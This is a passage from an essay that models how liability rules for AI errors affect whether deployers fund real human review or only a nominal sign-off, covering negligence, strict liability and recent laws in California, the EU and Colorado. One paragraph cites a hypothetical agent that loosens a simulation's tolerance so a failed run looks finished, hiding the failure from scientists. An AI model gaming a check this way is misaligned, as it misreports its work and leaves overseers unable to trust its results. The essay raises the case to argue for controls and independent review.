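| The deployer, for every AI or human error | 700,000 | 300,000 | 305,000 | 280,000 | Real review |
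| The developer, for every AI error | 250,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 80,000 | AI alone |
| The deployer, unless it has documented a review | 250,000 | 240,000 | 10,000 | 80,000 | Nominal sign-off |

Real review has the lowest social cost in this example, but only two of the rules lead the organization to choose it.

### Making the reviewer pay

A person injured by a wrong output could bring a negligence claim against the reviewer who approved it. If the reviewer had to pay and her employer did not, the employer's only cost under either form of review would be wages. Nominal sign-off would then save the employer 70,000 compared with real review, up from 51,000.

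The reviewer can do little to help, because she doesn't set her own workload. Even in a single case, she may have no choice that protects her from blame. *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, by the lawyer Nanda Min Htin, describes social workers who use predictive algorithms. If they override the algorithm and a tragedy follows, people blame them for ignoring the data. If they follow it and it discriminates, people blame them for that too. Htin argues that a regulator who demands a task people can't reliably perform is in effect demanding a breach of duty.

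American courts generally add an employee's fault to the employer's, so employers seldom escape liability completely. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case in which the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court treated the employer as 64% at fault, which put it above the 60% threshold at which the state makes a defendant liable for the other defendants' shares too. An employer therefore gains little in court by blaming its own reviewer. It might gain more by hiring an outside firm to sign off instead, because companies usually face less liability for a contractor's negligence than for an employee's.

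The reviewer is also often the wrong person to hold liable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the supervisor who approves the last step can be liable when the designer of the component that caused the error is not. The designer then has too little reason to fix the component.

### Making a careless deployer pay

The organization decides how many reviewers to hire, so its own negligence is a better target for liability. Courts often use Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Replacing nominal sign-off with real review costs 70,000 and prevents 95,000 in harm, so an organization that keeps nominal sign-off is negligent by this test. Lawyers could also call this negligent supervision, a theory that *Inherent and emergent liability issues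 in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) applies to people who fail to oversee their AI agents.

If courts could recognize real review, the blame share for nominal sign-off would rise to 0.8, the same as for AI alone, and real review would be by far the cheapest option. But a court may have as much trouble as an auditor distinguishing real review from nominal sign-off. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, calls visible procedures, such as assigning and training somebody, "a poor proxy" for the ability to oversee an AI system. If a court accepts training certificates and a log of approvals as reasonable care, the blame share for nominal sign-off falls back to 0.2 or lower.

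A negligence rule also rewards real review only if enough injured people recover their losses. Suppose courts never made a mistake and a careful deployer paid nothing. Real review would cost 80,000, and nominal sign-off would cost 10,000 plus whatever part of the 295,000 in harm the victims recovered. Real review would be cheaper only if victims recovered more than about 24% of that harm. In the older malpractice research described above, only 1 in 15 patients injured by negligence received compensation. At that rate, nominal sign-off would cost about 30,000, so the organization would still choose it even with perfect courts.

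The Hand formula can also excuse a complete lack of review. Htin gives the example of an AI system that finds tumors from patterns no doctor can see. Checking its output might be practically impossible, so failing to check it would not be negligent. That is fair to the doctor, but the hospital would have little reason to take other precautions, such as tracking the system's error rate, unless courts asked about those too.

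### Making the deployer pay for every error

Under strict liability, nobody has to judge the quality of the review. The organization pays for its errors regardless of how its reviewers spent their time, so it has no reason to pay for a sign-off that costs more than the harm it prevents.

Strict liability also gives the organization a reason to stop reviewing at the right time. As the system improved, an organization that pays for every error would drop review once errors fell to 240, the point at which AI alone becomes best for society. Under the negligence rule in the table, it would keep paying for review until the system made fewer than 120 errors.

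The deterrent has to work before the AI system acts, since the system has nothing to lose. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, gives the example of an agent that has to recover a failed physics simulation. It could make the simulation finish by loosening a tolerance, which would hide the failure from the scientists. A human scientist who did this might fear for her career. With an agent, the organization has to turn its fear of liability into controls, such as limits on what the agent may change and records that someone else reviews.

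The main danger is a law that is strict about AI errors but lenient about human ones. If the blame share for human errors stayed at 0.1, using only people would cost the organization 250,000, less than any use of AI. The organization would then withhold the AI system, and the social cost would be 700,000 instead of 280,000. Raising the blame share for human errors to just over 0.16 would be enough to prevent this.

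Making the rule on AI errors more lenient would not reliably solve the problem, because no legislature could set the blame share precisely enough. If the share stays at 0.1 for human errors and is the same for all uses of AI, the organization chooses real review only when the AI share is between 0.80 and 0.85. It lets the AI system act alone if the share is lower and goes back to using people if it is higher.

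In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that companies should be liable for AI agents as they are for human staff. Equal treatment would remove the artificial advantage of human errors. But it would not by itself produce real review, since a refused applicant may have little chance of compensation whoever made the decision. If the blame share is the same in every case, the organization chooses real review only when that share is above 0.8. If one victim in four recovered anything, each of those victims would have to receive more than 3.2 times the actual harm to pass that threshold.

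Negligence can work even when victims recover only about a quarter of the harm, but courts have to be able to recognize real review. Courts don't need that ability under strict liability, which instead depends on victims recovering most of the harm. Strict liability is therefore more promising for car crashes, where people know they have been hurt, than for lending, where a creditworthy applicant may never learn that the refusal was a mistake.

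How much a lawmaker should worry about excessive liability depends on how good the AI system is. In the model, if liability drives the organization back to using people alone, society bears 420,000 more in costs than it would with real review, while nominal sign-off adds only 25,000. But if the system made 1,000 errors instead of 300, using people alone would be best. Under the original blame shares, the organization would still choose nominal sign-off, which would cost society about 293,000.

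### Making the developer pay

If the developer paid for every AI error and the deployer for none, the deployer would let the system act alone. In the model, this is only slightly worse for society than real review, and the developer would have a strong reason to make the system more accurate. In practice, a deployer that pays nothing might also use the system carelessly, for instance on patients very different from those in the developer's tests.

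Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2022), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a rule they call manufacturer residual liability. Robot operators and victims pay for accidents caused by their own negligence, and the manufacturer pays for the rest. Parisi, in *Liability or no liability?*, adds that the manufacturer would pay even when the robot had no defect. This gives operators a reason to be careful and manufacturers a reason to make safer robots. The manufacturer's expected payments also raise the price of unsafe robots, so people buy and use them less.

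Under this rule, an organization in the model that chose nominal sign-off would be negligent and would face the full 305,000. With real review, it would pay only the 80,000 in wages, and the developer would pay for the remaining 200 errors. If the developer could halve those errors for 60,000, it would, because it would then pay 100,000 less for errors.

The proposal still depends on courts recognizing a careless operator. If they accepted a signature as proof of care, the organization would pay 10,000 and the developer 295,000. The developer might then police its customers, for example by refusing to sell to a lender that won't share its reviewers' test results. The developer could probably police them better than a court could, since it knows where its system tends to fail.

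Liability is less useful when the problem is inattention. Htin cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, whose pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes after the autothrottle malfunctioned. Their own lives were at stake, so the threat of a lawsuit would hardly have made them more attentive. When people can't stay alert by trying harder, it makes more sense to hold liable those who can change the task: the deployer that sets the workload and the developer that designs the screen. Obidzinski and Oytana's model, described earlier, supports a similar division of liability when users overestimate an algorithm.

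### A defense for documented review

Organizations often ask for a *safe harbor*, a rule that protects them from liability if they take certain steps. Under the one Htin proposes, following any widely recognized standard for managing AI risk would count as initial evidence of reasonable care. He reports that Texas already protects developers who comply with a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

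This kind of defense gives organizations clear instructions and may encourage cautious ones to use AI. But if it depends on documents, it rewards whoever produces them most cheaply. An organization with nominal sign-off can write an oversight policy, train its signer and log approvals for about the same price as one with real review. In the model, a complete defense removes the blame cost from both, so nominal sign-off has the same advantage as when the reviewer pays.

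Documents that only careful organizations can produce would work better. In the model, real reviewers catch a third of the AI system's errors and the signer catches fewer than 2%. Suppose an auditor plants 50 errors and requires reviewers to catch at least eight. The real reviewers would fail this test less than 1% of the time, and the signer would almost never pass it. A defense based on such measurements would need several safeguards:

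- As in the test described earlier, an outside auditor chooses the errors and the dates, and also counts the correct decisions that reviewers spoil.
- The test covers the kind of decision in dispute and was recent when the harm occurred.
- Protection grows with the measured result, because a single pass mark gives organizations a reason to buy the cheapest review that passes.
- An organization without reviewers can qualify if its final decisions are accurate enough.

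The last safeguard keeps the defense from prolonging human review after it stops being useful. If the system made only 100 errors, AI alone would cost society 100,000, while real review would cost about 147,000. If the defense required human review, organizations might keep their reviewers despite the higher cost.

Tests also cost money. If the organization's blame share is 0.8 for AI alone or nominal sign-off and 0.2 for real review, it would pay up to 120,000 a year for a test that proved its review was real. But real review is worth only 20,000 more to society than AI alone, so a test that cost 50,000 a year would benefit the organization while costing society more than it gained. Occasional tests of randomly chosen organizations would be cheaper, especially if one auditor could reuse the same set of planted errors at several lenders without reviewers learning to recognize it.

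### Records that help the other side

An organization that tests how well its reviewers catch errors also creates evidence against itself. If a test showed that the reviewers missed two-thirds of the planted errors, a lawyer for an injured person could argue that the organization knew its review was weak and kept using it. The lender's lawyers might therefore advise against testing. Their concern is realistic, since the court in the UnitedHealth case ordered the company to hand over documents on how it evaluated its staff.

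A legislature could keep test results out of lawsuits to encourage honest testing, but injured people would then lose some of the best evidence about the review. Courts could instead presume that an untested review was nominal, so that having no records would no longer protect the organization. This would extend the Amsterdam court's approach, which held the lack of evidence against Uber. In the model, the organization would then choose tested review over AI alone whenever its test results left it with a blame share below 0.8, ignoring the cost of the test, so even mediocre results would probably be good enough.

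### Deployers that stay away or cannot pay

Htin objects that strict liability discourages innovation and could stifle open-source development, because developers would pay for misuse they couldn't foresee. Negligence can also deter useful products. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that a higher standard of care for specialized AI agents could lead large developers to avoid building them. Schneier favors liability but acknowledges that it could make many current uses of AI agents commercially unviable.

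Giving up a use of AI is a good result if its harms outweigh its benefits, but a bad one if the organization does so only because it isn't held liable for the greater harm its staff do. Critics and supporters of liability could both test their case by measuring the human error rate, which seldom comes up in lawsuits over AI.

The opposite problem arises when a deployer has too little money. Suppose an organization is strictly liable for every error but can pay no more than 150,000 in damages a year, so victims bear the rest of the harm. It pays the full 150,000 whichever option it chooses, plus the wages of any reviewers. Its total cost is therefore 150,000 if the AI system acts alone, 160,000 with nominal sign-off and 230,000 with real review. It would choose real review only if it could pay more than 280,000 in damages.

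Compulsory insurance would help compensate victims. It would improve review only if the insurer checked how the reviewers worked and charged careless organizations more. Htin expects insurers to do this, since a lower premium can make a precaution worth buying. But insurers can withdraw cover, and Bauer describes exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. A company that loses its cover can pay only with its own money, so large liabilities may have less effect on its behavior.

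### California bars one excuse

California's Assembly Bill 316 addresses the excuse that the machine did it. The bill passed its final Assembly roll call without a dissenting vote and became law in October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*). It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Labor unions supported the bill, while the technology group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 316 (Krell)*).

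Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still dispute whether the AI caused the harm or whether the harm was foreseeable, and may present evidence that other people were at fault.

The law is therefore narrower than strict liability. An injured person still has to establish a legal basis for the claim, such as negligence, and the lender can still blame the developer. The law also does not distinguish real review from a signature. Suppose the excuse had kept the blame share for AI alone at 0.2. AI alone would then have cost the organization 60,000, less than the 69,000 for nominal sign-off. Removing the excuse could raise the share to 0.8 and lead the organization to add a signature that prevents almost no harm.

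Blaming the AI may not protect a company from liability. Schneier recounts that Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. He also describes a June 2026 German ruling that held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries and rejected the defense that users could check the answers themselves. That defense treats every customer as an unpaid reviewer, so rejecting it stops companies from relying on a form of nominal sign-off that takes them especially little effort.

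### Europe makes developers liable for injuries

The EU has chosen strict liability for developers, but only for certain kinds of harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, explicitly treats software as a product and covers products that enter the market or first come into use from December 9, 2026. Member states have to write the rules into national law. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet sent its bill to parliament on December 4.

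Under the directive, a person can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. Property and data used only for work don't count. A refused loan causes none of these harms, so the directive doesn't help the lender's applicants. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that lose a customer's money. A patient injured by a medical AI system could have a claim.

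The manufacturer pays regardless of how careful it was, but only if the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. One missed tumor would not necessarily make a generally accurate system defective. This rule is weaker than the model's, under which the developer pays for every AI error.

Several provisions make it easier to prove a case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the injured person has shown that the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. It must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered. Once the AI Act's duty to design for effective oversight applies, a developer that ignores it could face this presumption. The manufacturer may try to disprove any of these presumptions.

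The directive also limits what a developer can gain by having a person approve its system's output. The developer's liability to the injured person does not shrink because someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm. If a defective system misses a tumor and a doctor approves the result, the developer still owes the patient full compensation, though national law may let it recover some of the money from the hospital. The developer also can't limit its liability to the patient by contract.

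The directive mostly doesn't cover hospitals that only use a system, and patients have to sue them under national law. But an organization counts as a manufacturer if it builds a product for its own use, or if it substantially modifies a product and puts it into service. This gives hospitals another reason to buy AI systems instead of building them.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have helped people who sue over fault. Bauer describes it as a change to civil procedure that would have dealt with problems of evidence in AI cases. Without it, an injured patient may find it easier to use the new presumptions to sue the developer than to sue a hospital whose reviewers approved everything. If most patients sue developers, and developers seldom recover money from hospitals, hospitals will have less reason to pay for real review.

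The withdrawal is still controversial. In an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, while the center-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### Colorado divides the fault

Colorado's governor signed a law on May 14, 2026 that replaced the state's broader AI Act of 2024, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions from January 1, 2027 and covers lending, hiring, housing and several other fields. If someone sues for discrimination under state law over a decision that the covered technology materially influenced, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer based on each one's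 share. Existing law still governs other wrongful refusals.

Under Colorado's law, the developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. The law creates no new duty for one company to pay the other's share. It also voids contract terms in which one company promises to cover another's liability for that other company's own discriminatory use of the technology, with an exception that protects developers when a customer misuses their system. The developer's offer to pay for all the lender's wrongful refusals would therefore be partly unenforceable, though the lender may still buy insurance.

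Dividing fault can weaken everyone's incentives. Suppose courts always assigned the lender 40% of the fault, regardless of how it reviewed decisions. In the model, AI alone would cost the lender 120,000, nominal sign-off 128,000 and real review 160,000, so it would let the system act alone. If courts instead assigned it 60% without real review and 20% with it, the costs would be 180,000, 187,000 and 120,000, and the lender would choose real review. Its choice depends less on the size of its share than on how much real review reduces that share.

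The law's definition of "meaningful human review" is a useful starting point for courts, although it was written for a different purpose. The law lets people who receive an adverse decision request such a review where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence, understand the system's main limitations, and "not default to the system output". When comparing fault, a court could ask whether a lender's ordinary review meets the same definition.

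Complying with Colorado's law is not a defense to other claims, so paperwork alone does not shield a company from them. But enforcement of the law itself looks weak. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties on notices, records and review, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one full-time employee's time.

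### Three proposals for reform

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Under this rule, an injured person can collect full compensation from any one defendant who is at fault. The rule matters most when another defendant can't pay.

The juror described earlier assigned 25% of the fault to the victim, 45% to the user and 30% to the deployer in the second verdict. Suppose the loss is $100,000 and the user is broke. If each defendant pays only its own share, the victim gets $30,000. Under joint liability, the deployer also covers the user's share and pays $75,000. That is still $15,000 less than the victim would have received under the juror's original view, which put the victim's fault at 10%. Joint liability can make up for blame that moves to a user who can't pay, but not for blame that moves to the victim.

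The proposal's effect on review is less certain because it applies only to careless deployers, so a court must again decide whether a signature was enough. If courts can judge this correctly, the larger payments give deployers more reason to conduct real reviews. Otherwise, careless deployers will escape liability, and a careful one might pay everyone's share after a small lapse. In Nguyen and colleagues' illustration of the general doctrine, a rich defendant with 1% of the fault may have to pay $99,000 of a $100,000 loss. Deployers who fear such an outcome might withhold AI, so the proposal is safer where courts have good evidence about reviewers.

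Htin proposes a more detailed standard of negligence. Deployers would have to design the reviewer's job around human abilities, for instance by having a judge write down her reasoning before she sees a risk score, and train people on how the system fails. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust, and courts would presume negligence after an unexplained harm unless the developer had followed a recognized process. Developers and deployers would both have to monitor the system after release, and deployers would report major failures and near misses to a central database.

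This would improve on a rule that makes liability depend only on whether a human was present. But several of the duties are procedural, and the experiments described earlier give only mixed evidence that judging first or extra training helps reviewers catch errors. A court that treated these steps as proof of care would again be rewarding organizations for producing documents. The reporting duty is the most valuable part of the proposal, because courts can't apply the Hand formula sensibly without knowing how often systems and their reviewers fail. Organizations will report honestly only if the reports don't automatically count against them in court.

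Bauer suggests relying on contracts while the law remains unsettled. A firm that supplies reviewers could promise to pay for each error they miss, which a firm supplying only signatures could not afford to match. In the model, real reviewers cost 70,000 more than signatures and miss 95 fewer errors, so they are cheaper for the firm if it has to pay more than about 740 per missed error. But if only half of the missed errors are discovered, the firm has to promise about 1,470 for each discovered error, although the error caused only 1,000 in harm.

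Courts may refuse to enforce a promise to pay more than the actual loss. In Bauer's model, courts in the United States and Austria would refuse, while English courts can enforce the promise if the customer has a legitimate interest in it. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has recognized keeping human reviewers capable as such an interest. Until one does, the promise will work best for decisions whose errors nearly always come to light, such as a missed fracture that shows up on the next scan, and worst for refused loans.
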